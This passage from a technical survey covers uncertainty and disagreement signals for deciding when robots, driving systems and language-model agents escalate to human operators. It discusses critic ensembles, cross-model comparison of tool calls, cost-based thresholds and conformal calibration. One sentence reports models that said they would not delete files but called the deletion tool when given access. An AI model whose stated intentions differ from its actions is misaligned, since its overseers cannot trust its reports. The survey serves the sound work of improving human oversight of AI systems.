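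In *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, Nuttall (2022) retested the idea on four standard control tasks, using separate networks instead of heads. In a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 200, the ensemble triggered only about one request for advice in the first 30 episodes, when it was scoring 51. A single network that predicted the variance of its own target values triggered 262 requests and scored 165. This is probably because new networks all output values near zero, so their estimates agree before they have learned anything. The fixed random networks of Hoel and colleagues are meant to prevent this.

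Over all of training, the variance-predicting network did significantly better than the ensemble on two tasks and about as well on the other two. Nuttall also compared the Q-values with returns from repeated runs and found that both methods mostly underestimated their uncertainty.

More recent work no longer relies on disagreement alone. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) treats asking for help as an action with its own Q-value, which depends on the operator's expertise and on whether help is likely to speed up the task. This method directly accounts for how useful the operator is, but the robot needs data on what happened after earlier requests.

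### Disagreement between critics and chance in the outcome

A critic can predict a range of possible returns as well as their mean. The variance of this range says how much luck affects the outcome, and it differs from the spread between critics. If an engineer picks one of several critics at random and draws a return from its prediction, the total variance is

average of the critics' predicted variances + variance of the critics' means.

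Suppose two critics both predict that an action beside a trap will return +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. Each predicts a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.64. Because they agree, all the variance is aleatoric. If instead one critic predicts +1 with probability 1 and the other predicts −1 with probability 1, each predicts zero variance, but the variance of their means is 1, all of it epistemic.

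Singi and colleagues used the predicted variance of the return to decide when to call an expert. Alongside the Q-values, their robot learned M, the average of the squared return, and calculated this variance as M − Q². This requires neither a second policy nor an expert during training. In the simulated world where the robot's moves often slipped, the variance was highest near traps.

Another test used a maze in which the robot saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it. Different places could look identical, so the same move sometimes led to the goal and sometimes to a wall. More experience with the same limited view would not remove this variance, but an expert who could see the whole maze knew where the robot was. However, a critic may predict a narrow range in a situation it has never encountered, and in that case only disagreement with another critic can reveal the problem.

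For this reason, two driving systems measure both quantities. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses them to adjust how strictly a safety controller corrects the car's actions. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* by Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), a learner receives advice from an expert policy when either quantity is high compared with its recent values.

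One version of the method measured disagreement by comparing the full ranges of returns that the heads predicted. It sorted each head's possible returns from worst to best and averaged the absolute differences between matching positions. If one head predicts a certain return of 0 and another predicts +1 or −1 with equal probability, their means are the same but this distance is 1. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, advice raised the success rate by 5–7% over the same learning algorithm without it. This comparison shows that the complete system helped, but not how much of the gain came from measuring disagreement.

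### Reward scales and means near zero

The gap and the predicted loss are in units of reward, so they depend on an arbitrary scale. If designers multiply every reward by 10, both scores rise tenfold and the variance rises a hundredfold, although the best action in every situation stays the same. In Nuttall's experiments, the thresholds ranged from 0.05 for swinging up a jointed pendulum to 16 for landing a spacecraft. A threshold copied from another task is therefore meaningless unless the rewards are on the same scale.

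Relative spread does not change when every reward is multiplied by the same number, but it does change when a constant is added. Suppose two critics' estimates for an action are 0.1 and −0.1. Their mean is zero, so the relative spread is infinite. If the designers add 0.1 to the reward at every step of a task that never ends, and the discount factor is 0.99, every Q-value rises by 10. The estimates become 10.1 and 9.9, and the relative spread falls to 0.01, which would be within Hoel and colleagues' limit. The estimates still differ by 0.2, and the best action has not changed.

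The limit of 0.02 is also less strict than it looks, because it applies to the standard deviation divided by the mean. A truck that earned 1 point per second forever would have a Q-value of about 100, so the ten critics could have a standard deviation of 2, a fifth of the penalty for a collision, and still be within the limit. If the software divides by the mean itself instead of its absolute value, a negative mean makes the ratio negative, and any amount of disagreement passes.

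The predicted loss avoids some of these difficulties because it compares two values from the same critic, so a constant added to both cancels out. It still depends on the scale of the values, but designers can choose a meaningful scale by assigning the operator's time a penalty in the same units as the penalty for a late parcel or a collision.

### Critics with different aims

Two policies from different makers may have learned from different rewards. If one maker rewards a delivery with 1 point and the other with 100, their critics' value estimates will be far apart even when the policies always act alike. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) faced a similar problem in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)* when they compared learning algorithms whose Q-values were on different scales. They rescaled each algorithm's predictions to match the mean and standard deviation of its actual returns.

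Rescaling the value estimates cannot correct for a difference in the policies' goals. If one policy is rewarded for speed and the other for saving battery power, each policy's critic may correctly assign a lower value to the other policy's action. An alarm would then reflect a disagreement about the robot's goal, which an operator cannot settle by looking at the robot's surroundings.

Even with identical rewards, a Q-value depends on what the robot does afterwards. Each critic normally estimates the return if its own policy stays in control. If only the second policy can reverse out of a narrow passage, its critic may value entering the passage at 0.8 while the primary critic values it at −1. Both estimates are correct for their own policies, but the second is too optimistic for a robot that the primary policy will steer.

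### Critics trained towards the same target

Comparing critics is useful only if they can make different mistakes, and a common training method works against this. A critic learns from recorded steps. For each step, it adjusts its estimate towards a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the next action:

target = r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Many robot control algorithms already train two critics towards one shared target, usually based on the lower of their two estimates to guard against overestimation. An engineer might be tempted to use these two critics for the comparison as well.

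Suppose a familiar doorway leads into an unfamiliar room, which one critic values at 3 and the other at 1. There is no reward for entering, and the discount factor is 0.99. If each critic is trained on its own target, they learn to value entering at 2.97 and 0.99, and the gap of 1.98 can trigger a call to the operator while the robot is still outside. If they share a target based on the lower estimate, both learn a value of 0.99. The gap at the doorway is then zero, so disagreement can't trigger a call until the robot is in the room.

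In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) studied a related problem in learning from fixed recordings. They estimated an action's value cautiously by subtracting the standard deviation of the critics' estimates from their mean. They proved that, for extremely wide networks, this deduction can become a bonus when the critics share targets, so the robot values an action more highly because the critics disagree. This cannot happen with independent targets. In a simple numerical test with shared targets, at least one action received such a bonus in 221 of 1,000 runs.

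The difference also affected how well a simulated four-legged robot learned to cross mazes from recordings. Critics with independent targets did better than earlier methods, while both versions with shared targets failed completely, even though the programs differed by only two lines of code. Ensembles of heads on a shared network were also unreliable in these mazes, which is a reason for caution about the five-headed network of Da Silva and colleagues. These experiments measured the robot's performance and did not test how well the critics' disagreement predicted mistakes.

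Separate targets cannot prevent two critics from overestimating the same unfamiliar action. Suppose that in all the recordings the robot drove at up to 2 m/s and faster deliveries earned more. Both critics may extend this trend and give 4 m/s the highest value, and the recordings contain no data at that speed to correct them. The targets can make the error worse, because a policy trained to choose actions with high Q-values will pick 4 m/s as the next action, which carries the inflated value back to earlier steps.

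An error that all critics share, however large, does not affect the gap between their estimates. In a bus simulation by Zhang and colleagues, ten critics trained towards the lowest of their estimates undervalued the buses' returns by 673 points on average. When the critics were trained towards the mean instead, they overvalued the returns by 16 points on average. Both errors were measured against the actual returns, which a robot does not have when it must decide whether to call an operator.

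## Comparing the answers and actions of two language models

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The result may be an answer or a tool call, a structured request that another program carries out. Suppose the delivery company uses one model to answer customers and change their bookings, and runs a second model from another developer alongside it. Neither comes with a critic, so the engineers must compare the models' probabilities or their outputs.

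### Why next-token probabilities are hard to compare

KL divergence requires both policies to choose from the same list of actions, but separately built models often have different vocabularies. One may have a single token for "Thursday" while the other builds the word from "Thurs" and "day". The probabilities may also be hidden. *OpenHalDet* (2026) describes closed models that outsiders can query but not inspect, so only the text is available. However, *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) notes that hosting companies reveal token probabilities for most models of the size used in that paper.

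Even with a shared vocabulary, comparing token probabilities would partly measure wording. Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will come. One model begins its answer with "On" and the other with "Your", each with probability 0.95. The total variation at the first token is at least 0.90, although both answers will say Thursday. Averaging over tokens can also hide a difference in meaning. If two models write the same 20-token sentence except for the day, and the KL divergence is 4.45 at that token and zero elsewhere, the average per token is only 0.22.

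### Matching answers and grouping them by meaning

When the answer is a label, a number or a letter in a multiple-choice test, software can check whether the two models' answers match. Exact matching fails for free text, where "Thursday" and "11 June" may be the same answer.

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared the meanings of two language models' answers using an entailment model, a smaller network that estimates whether one statement follows from another. They drew ten answers from each language model, scored all 100 cross-model pairs between 0 and 1, and subtracted the average score from 1 to get a cross-model distance. The same calculation on pairs of answers from one model gives its self-distance.

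*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty as the cross-model distance minus the primary model's self-distance. Like mutual information, this score is unaffected by harmless variety that both models share. If a customer can collect a parcel from either a shop or a locker and both models name each place half the time, both distances are 0.5 and the score is zero.

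But the subtraction can also hide a mistake. If the primary model names each place half the time and the other model always names the shop, the score is again 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even if there is no locker. Hamidieh and colleagues' total score adds the self-distance back, which leaves only the cross-model distance. That distance is 0.5 whether the locker doesn't exist or both places are right.

### Scoring one model's answer with the other

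Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, let the second model read the primary model's answer and measure how improbable it finds each token. If the answer has T tokens and q is the second model's probability for each token, given the question and the preceding tokens, the score is

cross-model perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ ln q(token)].

If the second model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the answer's perplexity is 10. If it gives both tokens 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1. The second model can split the text into its own tokens, so the two models can have different vocabularies, and the check doesn't need the primary model's probabilities. It takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text.

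This method is also sensitive to wording. If the second model gives "11 June" a high probability, it may give "Thursday" a low one and raise a false alarm, even though both refer to the same day. Gorbett and Jana found that cross-model entropy, the second model's uncertainty averaged across token positions, was less sensitive to paraphrase. It depends less on which tokens the primary model chose.

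### Comparing tool calls before execution

For a tool call, the comparison should be about its effect. Suppose a customer will be away until Thursday, and the two models propose these calls:

| | Primary model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | reschedule | reschedule |
| Parcel | "4471" | 4471 |
| Date | "2026-06-11" | "Thursday 11 June" |
| Note to driver | "Customer away until Thursday" | "Nobody home before Thursday" |

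The software holds both calls and converts the parcel numbers and dates to a common format. It then requires exact matches for the tool, parcel and date, and compares the notes by meaning. The calls have the same effect, so the primary model's call goes ahead.

Another customer asks to cancel a delivery:

| | Primary model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | cancel | cancel |
| Customer | 208 | 208 |
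| Deliveries | "all" | "next" |
| Reason | "Customer on holiday" | "Customer on holiday" |

The two models' calls differ by only one word, but the primary model's call would cancel every delivery the customer has booked, so the software should stop and ask a person. A measure of text similarity would wrongly rank the rescheduling case as the greater disagreement, because the calls in that case differ in every argument.

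*DelegationBench* (2026) shows that exact matching can cause many false alarms. The benchmark gave ten models a candidate action and checked whether their tool calls reproduced it. Exact matching rejected 477 of 1,133 calls to the right tool (42%), and a human audit found that differences in representation were a major reason for wrong rejections. Comparing only tool names would have flagged almost no runs, since only 5 of 1,435 valid runs used a different tool. The benchmark compared each model's calls with a fixed action, so it does not measure how often two models' calls would differ from each other.

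Engineers should compare the models' tool calls rather than what the models say they would do. In one *DelegationBench* scenario about deleting files, several models said they would not act when they only had to state a decision, but called the tool when they had access to it. The reasoning before a call is also a poor basis for comparison. Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps by a language model in simulated household tasks as correct or incorrect. The acting model's average token entropy distinguished correct from incorrect steps better when measured on the action than on the reasoning.

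### Errors that repeated sampling misses

A company could do without a second model by asking the primary model the same question several times. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well this works on science and trivia questions. For every wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning.

Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy, which groups one model's answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups, scored 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied between samples. On self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, it scored 0.36–0.54, often worse than guessing. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller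 ones but about as many self-consistent errors. A better primary model may therefore make a higher share of errors that resampling can't detect.

A second model can help because it often makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues trained one small classifier on the primary model's internal response to each answer and another on a second model's, and combined the two. This raised the AUROC by 0.05–0.10 on self-consistent errors from a dataset that the classifiers had not trained on. However, the method requires labelled answers and access to both models' internals.

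Gorbett and Jana tested pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions, trivia and maths problems. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points.

| Error score | Exam questions | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the two models' answers match | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
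| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers from one model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Asking the second model if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Simply checking whether the two models' answers matched beat repeated sampling on three of the four tests and nearly equalled it on the fourth. But in these pairs the second model was always more accurate. In some of the maths pairs it solved 90% of the problems and the primary model less than 40%, so nearly every disagreement was the primary model's mistake. A company with such a second model would do better to use it as the primary model. For one pair with almost equal accuracy on trivia, cross-model perplexity scored 0.42, while the primary model's entropy scored 0.85.

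Hamidieh and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using five models of similar size and ability on ten tasks. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, so both methods used the same number of samples. Cross-model distance had the higher average AUROC on every task, and led by 0.15 on questions that require combining facts from several documents. On short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

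The practical gain was smaller. If a system had sent the most uncertain fifth of cases for review, using cross-model distance would have raised accuracy on the remaining multi-document questions from 66.2% to 69.2%. On questions about common misconceptions, accuracy would have fallen from 75.0% to 73.0%, and on the other eight tasks it would have changed by less than 1.5 points. Epistemic uncertainty worked best on tasks with one right answer that most of the models could give, and poorly on summaries, because two good summaries can differ widely.

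Some researchers disagree about when to consult the second model. To save computing, Xue and colleagues accepted an answer when the primary model's samples agreed closely, rejected it when they disagreed strongly, and consulted the second model only in between. Across 20 pairs of models, adding the second model improved detection. With the strongest second model, checking 72–87% of questions, depending on the dataset, achieved 95% of the maximum gain. But this rule accepts self-consistent errors without checking them. Hamidieh and colleagues found that, among the 5% of answers where the primary model was most consistent, epistemic uncertainty was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A company that wants to catch confident mistakes should therefore run the second model on every consequential action, even though this takes more computing.

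### Studies in which people review the cases

In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (2026), Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle propose having three models decide whether a paper belongs in a scientific review, with people deciding whenever the models disagree. In *Beyond human gold standards* (2025), Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues used small models to identify drug trials and required a minimum number of them to agree. Both groups compared the models' decisions with those of human reviewers.

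| Task | Models that must agree | Left for a person | Accuracy on agreed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening 471 abstracts | 3 of 3 | 15% | 99% |
| Screening 132 abstracts | 3 of 3 | 43% | 81% |
| Identifying drug trials, 1,020 abstracts | 3 of 3 | 24% | 98% |
| Identifying drug trials, 1,020 abstracts | 4 of 5 | 13% | 98% |

On the 471 abstracts, a majority vote of the three models would have made about 24 mistakes. About 20 of these were among the 69 abstracts on which the models disagreed. Having people review those 69 would therefore have caught most of the mistakes, but the majority vote was already right on roughly seven in ten of the 69. On the 132 abstracts, people would have had to read far more, and the decisions the models agreed on would still often have been wrong.

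The human reviewers made mistakes too. Courvoisier and colleagues had another reviewer recheck 88 abstracts on which at least four models contradicted the human decision, and that reviewer changed the decision on 38. The reviewer could read the models' explanations, which may have influenced the result.

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a blind test of disagreements between two models. A home-care company's system decided which caregivers to contact, and a smaller model had learned from its decisions. The two disagreed in 77 of 880 cases, or 9%. A professional scheduler, who did not know which model had made which decision, sided with the smaller model in 48 of the 77. If the company's system were the primary policy and each disagreement triggered a call to an operator, 62% of the calls would have been useful. The scheduler also judged a sample of the 803 cases where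 the models agreed, and the published error rates imply that both were wrong in about 70 of the 803. Disagreement would therefore have exposed about 40% of the system's mistakes. The 62% and 40% figures depend on one scheduler's judgement.

*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on extracting 384 pieces of information from eight surgical studies, and proposed sending disagreements to people. The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct in 95% of cases, but the categories in its table add up to 88%. By the table's figures, neither model was fully correct in the remaining 45 cases, and a comparison could flag these only if the two answers differed.

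### Studies in which a stronger model stands in

Piatrashyn and colleagues replaced the human operator with a stronger model. A smaller model, Qwen3-80B, carried out simulated household tasks described in text and handed a step to GPT-5.2 when its perplexity on its own action exceeded a threshold. This trigger measured the smaller model's uncertainty, not disagreement between the models. With about 15% of steps handed over, the success rate rose from 68% to 81%, about as high as GPT-5.2 achieved alone. Handing over steps at random raised it to 77%, so most of the improvement came from having the stronger model take some of the steps, regardless of which ones.

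The stand-in is not always stronger than the policy it helps. In *When to ASK*, language models advised a policy that had learned to cross a grid with holes. On the largest familiar grids, a language model with 3 billion parameters lowered the average reward from 0.79 to 0.71.

Experiments like these test whether a score picks out steps on which another model would do better, not whether a person would. GPT-5.2 was always available, worked from the same written record as the smaller model, and had its choice carried out automatically. A person may take several minutes to reply, misread the record or approve the proposed call out of habit. A person may also do better than any model standing in for one, for example by phoning the customer to ask which deliveries to cancel.

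## Setting the threshold that suspends autonomous execution

The right threshold depends on what mistakes and calls cost. Suppose a call costs the delivery company 1 unit, counting the operator's time and the customer's wait, and a mistake costs 20. If the robot has a 10% chance of making a mistake, acting costs 0.1 × 20 = 2 units on average, so it should call. If the chance is 3%, acting costs 0.6 units on average, so it should act. The two options cost the same at 5%.

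### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the robot's chosen action is correct. It should escalate when

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking,

which is the same as

p < 1 − (cost of asking)/(cost of a mistake).

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that no other threshold on p gives a lower expected cost if the probabilities are accurate, and that a constant bias in the probabilities raises the cost. If the robot in the example above overestimates p by 0.1, it keeps acting until its real chance of a mistake reaches 15% instead of 5%.

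This rule assumes that the operator is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that can pass a task to a more senior agent, replaces the 1 in the formula with q, the probability that the helper succeeds. With an operator who is right 90% of the time, the robot should call only if p is below 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. The penalty for asking must also include the risk of the fallback action, so the threshold on p should be lower for a car on a motorway than for a robot on a garden path.

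A language model that decides whether to escalate also applies a threshold, but often the wrong one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, with a prediction from a simple rule and that rule's accuracy in similar cases. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. If a mistake costs four times as much as calling the operator, the threshold should be 75%. GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice in 65% of cases by default, and in 87% when the researchers stated the costs and let it reason for longer.

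The researchers also trained a small model to work through the cost calculation. It chose correctly almost every time when they gave it the accuracy, p, but only about 84% of the time when it had to guess p. Applying the rule is therefore easier than finding p, and a disagreement score doesn't provide p directly.

### From a score to an error rate

A Jensen–Shannon score of 0.2 could mean a 2% chance of a mistake for one pair of policies and a 60% chance for another. To find the chance for a given pair, engineers can run both policies on recordings for which they know the correct action, group the situations by score and count the primary policy's mistakes in each group. The following numbers are invented and assign a penalty of 1 to a call and 20 to a mistake.

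| Disagreement score | Doorways | Mistakes | Error rate | Cost of acting | Cost of calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 700 | 7 | 1% | 140 | 700 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 150 | 6 | 4% | 120 | 150 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 200 | 100 |
| Above 0.4 | 50 | 15 | 30% | 300 | 50 |

The best threshold is 0.2, which gives a total cost of 140 + 120 + 100 + 50 = 410. The total is 440 at a threshold of 0.1 and 760 if the robot never calls. The choice should depend on the error rate at the threshold itself, because the average error rate above it can be misleading. At a threshold of 0.1, the robot would have been wrong at 31 of the 300 doorways it called about, or 10%, which makes the calls look worthwhile. But half of those doorways had an error rate of only 4%, and calling about them costs more than it saves.

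Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, put the same calculation in a formula:

J(τ) = C_err × Risk(τ) × Cov(τ) + C_def × [1 − Cov(τ)].

Here τ is the threshold, Cov is the share of situations in which the robot acts, and Risk is its error rate in those situations. C_err and C_def are the costs of a mistake and a call. For τ = 0.2 in the table, J is 20 × 13/1,000 + 0.15 = 0.41 per doorway. An engineer can compute J for each candidate threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest J. The formula leaves out the operator's mistakes. If the operator errs in a tenth of cases, each call costs 3 units instead of 1, and the best threshold in the table rises to 0.4. A company with a fixed number of operators may prefer to choose the threshold based on how much time the operators have available.

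But the table requires many recorded mistakes. Ten mistakes at 100 doorways are compatible with a true error rate from about 5% to 18%. If the operator sometimes errs, the group could fall on either side of the threshold within that range. The recordings must also contain easy and hard situations in realistic proportions, as the best-known experiment with this method illustrates.

### A neural network compared with Tesla Autopilot

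Fridman and colleagues used first-generation Tesla Autopilot as the primary policy. They had 420 hours of recordings from 16 cars under its control, and 6,500 disengagements, moments when the driver took back control or Autopilot returned it. They treated every disengagement as a sign that a person could handle the scene better, although a driver may take over just to leave the motorway.

The second policy was a neural network that predicted a steering angle from changes in the camera picture over the previous second. It learned from steering angles recorded while Autopilot was keeping the car in its lane, so it could have copied some of Autopilot's mistakes. Because cars mostly drive straight ahead, the researchers selected about 100,000 training frames with a more even mix of angles.

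Their comparison had three steps.

1. Limit both steering angles to between −10° and 10°, then divide by 10.
2. Take the difference between the two results in each video frame and add up the 30 differences from one second.
3. Warn the driver if the sum exceeds 10.

A sum of 10 corresponds to an average gap of about 3.3°. Because a single frame can add at most 2, the sum needs at least six frames, or a fifth of a second, to exceed the threshold. Limiting the angles also hides some large disagreements. For example, 12° and 40° both become 10°, so their difference counts as zero.

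The system was 90.4% accurate on a set of windows sampled evenly from disengagement periods and from other driving. A disengagement period ran from five seconds before the event to one second after it. The researchers varied the threshold and found that the average of the two error rates, for missed disengagement windows and for false alarms in other driving, was lowest at a threshold of 10, where it was 9.6%. The abstract describes the 90.4% differently, as the share of disengagements labelled challenging by human annotators that the system can predict. The figure may also be slightly too high for new driving, because 10 was the best threshold for these particular windows.

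On a real road, the two kinds of window are far from balanced. If all 6,500 disengagements fell within the 420 hours, their six-second periods add up to 10.8 hours, or 2.6% of the driving. If both error rates are 9.6%, an average hour looks like this:

| | Seconds near a disengagement | Other seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 84 | 337 |
| No warning | 9 | 3,170 |

The driver would see a warning for 421 seconds in each hour, and only one in five of those seconds would be near a disengagement. A system that never gave a warning would have an accuracy of 97.4%. For half of the warning seconds to be near a disengagement, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9.6% to 2.4% without the system missing any more disengagements.

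One useful warning in five may be acceptable for a driver who is already watching the road and can dismiss a false one at a glance. It would be a much greater burden on a remote operator, who has to study the scene each time. The count of useful warnings is also imprecise. It includes some warnings near a disengagement that came after the driver had already taken over, and it may leave out warnings about difficult scenes that Autopilot happened to get through.

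The researchers also installed the system in a Tesla Model S, where it updated its display in under 200 milliseconds. During an evening rush hour, it seemed to warn the driver of several difficult situations, but they did not measure how often it helped.

### Two image classifiers and a perfect reviewer

Fridman and colleagues also tested the idea on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The primary network, ResNet-50, and the second, VGG-16, gave different top answers for 11,645 images, or 23.3% of the test set. The researchers assumed that a person would review these images and label them all correctly.

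| | Top answer wrong | Correct answer not in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Primary network alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| Both networks combined, no reviewer | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| Reviewer sees a random 23.3% of images | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Reviewer sees the images with disagreement | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Combining the networks' answers hardly helped, but reviewing their disagreements removed more than half of the errors. The remaining errors, on 10.7% of the images, were all cases where both networks gave the same wrong answer. Since the networks agreed on 76.7% of the images, about one in seven of their agreed answers was wrong.

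The abstract describes disagreement as "sufficient to arbitrarily improve the accuracy" of the whole system, given human supervision of the disagreements. This experiment contradicts that claim. After the reviewer has corrected every disagreement, the error rate is still 10.7%, and checking those images more carefully cannot lower it. With a graded score, engineers could lower the threshold until the reviewer saw every image, and a perfect reviewer would then remove every error, but the same is true of expanding a random selection until it includes every image. The benefit of using disagreement is less work for the reviewer, who had to check only 23.3% of the images to reach an error rate of 10.7%, compared with 57.5% under random selection.

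The primary network was wrong on 62% of the images with disagreement, so under the cost rule, reviewing them is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than 1.6 times as much as a review. It was wrong on 14% of the others, so reviewing those too is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than about 7 times as much. Disagreement is therefore the right trigger when the ratio is between these limits, and a person should review every image when it is higher. The paper's title refers to "life-critical decisions", where a mistake usually costs far more than seven times as much as a review, so those decisions need a second policy whose agreement is a much more reliable sign that the primary network is right.

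A fallible reviewer changes the result less. If the reviewer mislabelled 5% of the images with disagreement, the error rate would rise from 10.7% to 11.9%.

### Thresholds from successful runs

A company cannot let its robots crash a few hundred times to collect failure data, but conformal calibration can set a threshold using only successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version of this method.

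1. Record N successful runs.
2. Find the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these N peaks from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a target false-alarm rate α, calculate (N + 1)(1 − α) and round it up. The peak at that position is the threshold.

With 20 runs and a target of 10%, 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19, so the threshold is the 19th smallest peak. If the next successful run is like the previous ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, and the probability of that is 2/21, or 9.5%.

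| Successful runs | Target | Threshold | Chance of a false alarm in a new successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 19th smallest peak | 9.5% |
| 19 | 5% | Largest peak | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | Largest peak | 9.1% |
| 10 | 5% | None | – |

Ten runs are too few for a 5% target because the calculation requires the 11th smallest peak, and there are only ten. Even if the threshold is the largest peak, the next run has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of exceeding it.

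*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that the limit covers false alarms at any point in a run because the method uses each run's peak. This is much more useful than a limit for each decision, since a run may contain hundreds of decisions. But the limit holds only on average over all the sets of 20 runs that the engineers might have recorded. An unlucky set may contain mostly runs with low peaks, which can make the threshold too low. With 20 runs and a 10% target, there is a 7% chance that the real false-alarm rate is above 20%.

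An engineer who sets the threshold at the 18th smallest of 20 peaks, because 18 is 90% of 20, gets a false-alarm rate of 3/21, or 14%, rather than the intended 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an uncorrected percentile of this kind and accordingly describes its false-alarm level as approximate. Huang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of two cameras, and the limit on false alarms applies to each camera, not to the pair. If either alarm can stop the robot, the combined false-alarm rate can be up to twice the target. Keeping the total below 5% would then require a target of 2.5% for each alarm and at least 39 successful runs.

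Conformal calibration does not limit how many failures the alarm misses. A randomly generated score would meet the same 10% false-alarm target but catch only about 10% of failures. Römer and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem. They set each threshold at the 90th percentile of the peak scores from 20 successful runs per task in simulation, or 10 on the robot arm. In the block-pushing test, the false-alarm rate was 11%, close to the target, but the alarm missed most of the failures.

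Engineers can measure how often an alarm misses failures by causing failures deliberately. Huang and colleagues tested their alarm on 90 natural failures and 230 induced ones, which they caused by, for example, displacing tissue, opening the gripper or freezing the camera image. With the wrist camera, the alarm caught 95.6% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Their score measured how far the camera images departed from normal execution, not disagreement between policies, but the same kind of test would work for both. Such a test can only cover failures that somebody thought of or that have already happened.

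A single threshold for the whole run can also miss scores that are unusual for one part of the run but normal for another. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this approach simple but conservative. Suppose the disagreement score normally reaches 0.5 when the robot turns through a gate and stays below 0.1 on a straight path. The threshold has to be above 0.5, so a score of 0.4 on the straight path triggers nothing, even though it is highly unusual there. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead uses a threshold that follows the average score of successful runs at each point in time, with a margin based on their usual spread. This works best when every run proceeds at a similar pace. A robot that waits half a minute for a pedestrian will reach the gate when the threshold is set for a straight path.

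### Waiting for the disagreement to persist

A disagreement score can jump for a moment because of a reflection or an unlucky sample, so many systems call the operator only if the disagreement persists. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for individual decisions on the training data and required two scores in a row above it.

On its own, this threshold would be far too low. If 5% of ordinary decisions exceed it and a run contains 40 decisions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Requiring two consecutive decisions to exceed it lowers this to about 9% if their scores are independent. They usually aren't, because whatever made the policies disagree at one decision is often still present at the next. This may be one reason many successful runs still triggered Chen and colleagues' alarm.

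The one-second sum in the Autopilot experiment has a similar effect, because a difference in one frame can't trigger a warning. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a moving average of 50 scores that gives more weight to recent ones. In each case, engineers should calibrate the threshold with the smoothed score, because a threshold based on raw peaks would be too high and would miss failures. Other rules accumulate evidence over the whole run.

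Waiting for a high score to persist delays the call to the operator. If a robot moving at 1 m/s makes one decision per second, it travels another metre before a second high score can confirm the first, which may be too far at the edge of a road. In *SAFe-Copilot*, Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues (2025) describe a system for a simulated car that instead asks for human input at the first frame in which its score passes the threshold. The score combines the spread of the planner's candidate paths in one frame with the change in their average from frame to frame, using weights set by trial. A rule that requires two consecutive high scores would also miss a disagreement that appears only at every other decision, while a rule that requires three of the last five would catch it. If the score hovers around the threshold, control may switch back and forth, which a separate, lower limit for returning control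 can reduce.

Chen and colleagues also compared four percentiles, still requiring two in a row. The table shows success rates on simulated household tasks, where each alarm triggered an automatic correction instead of a call to the operator.

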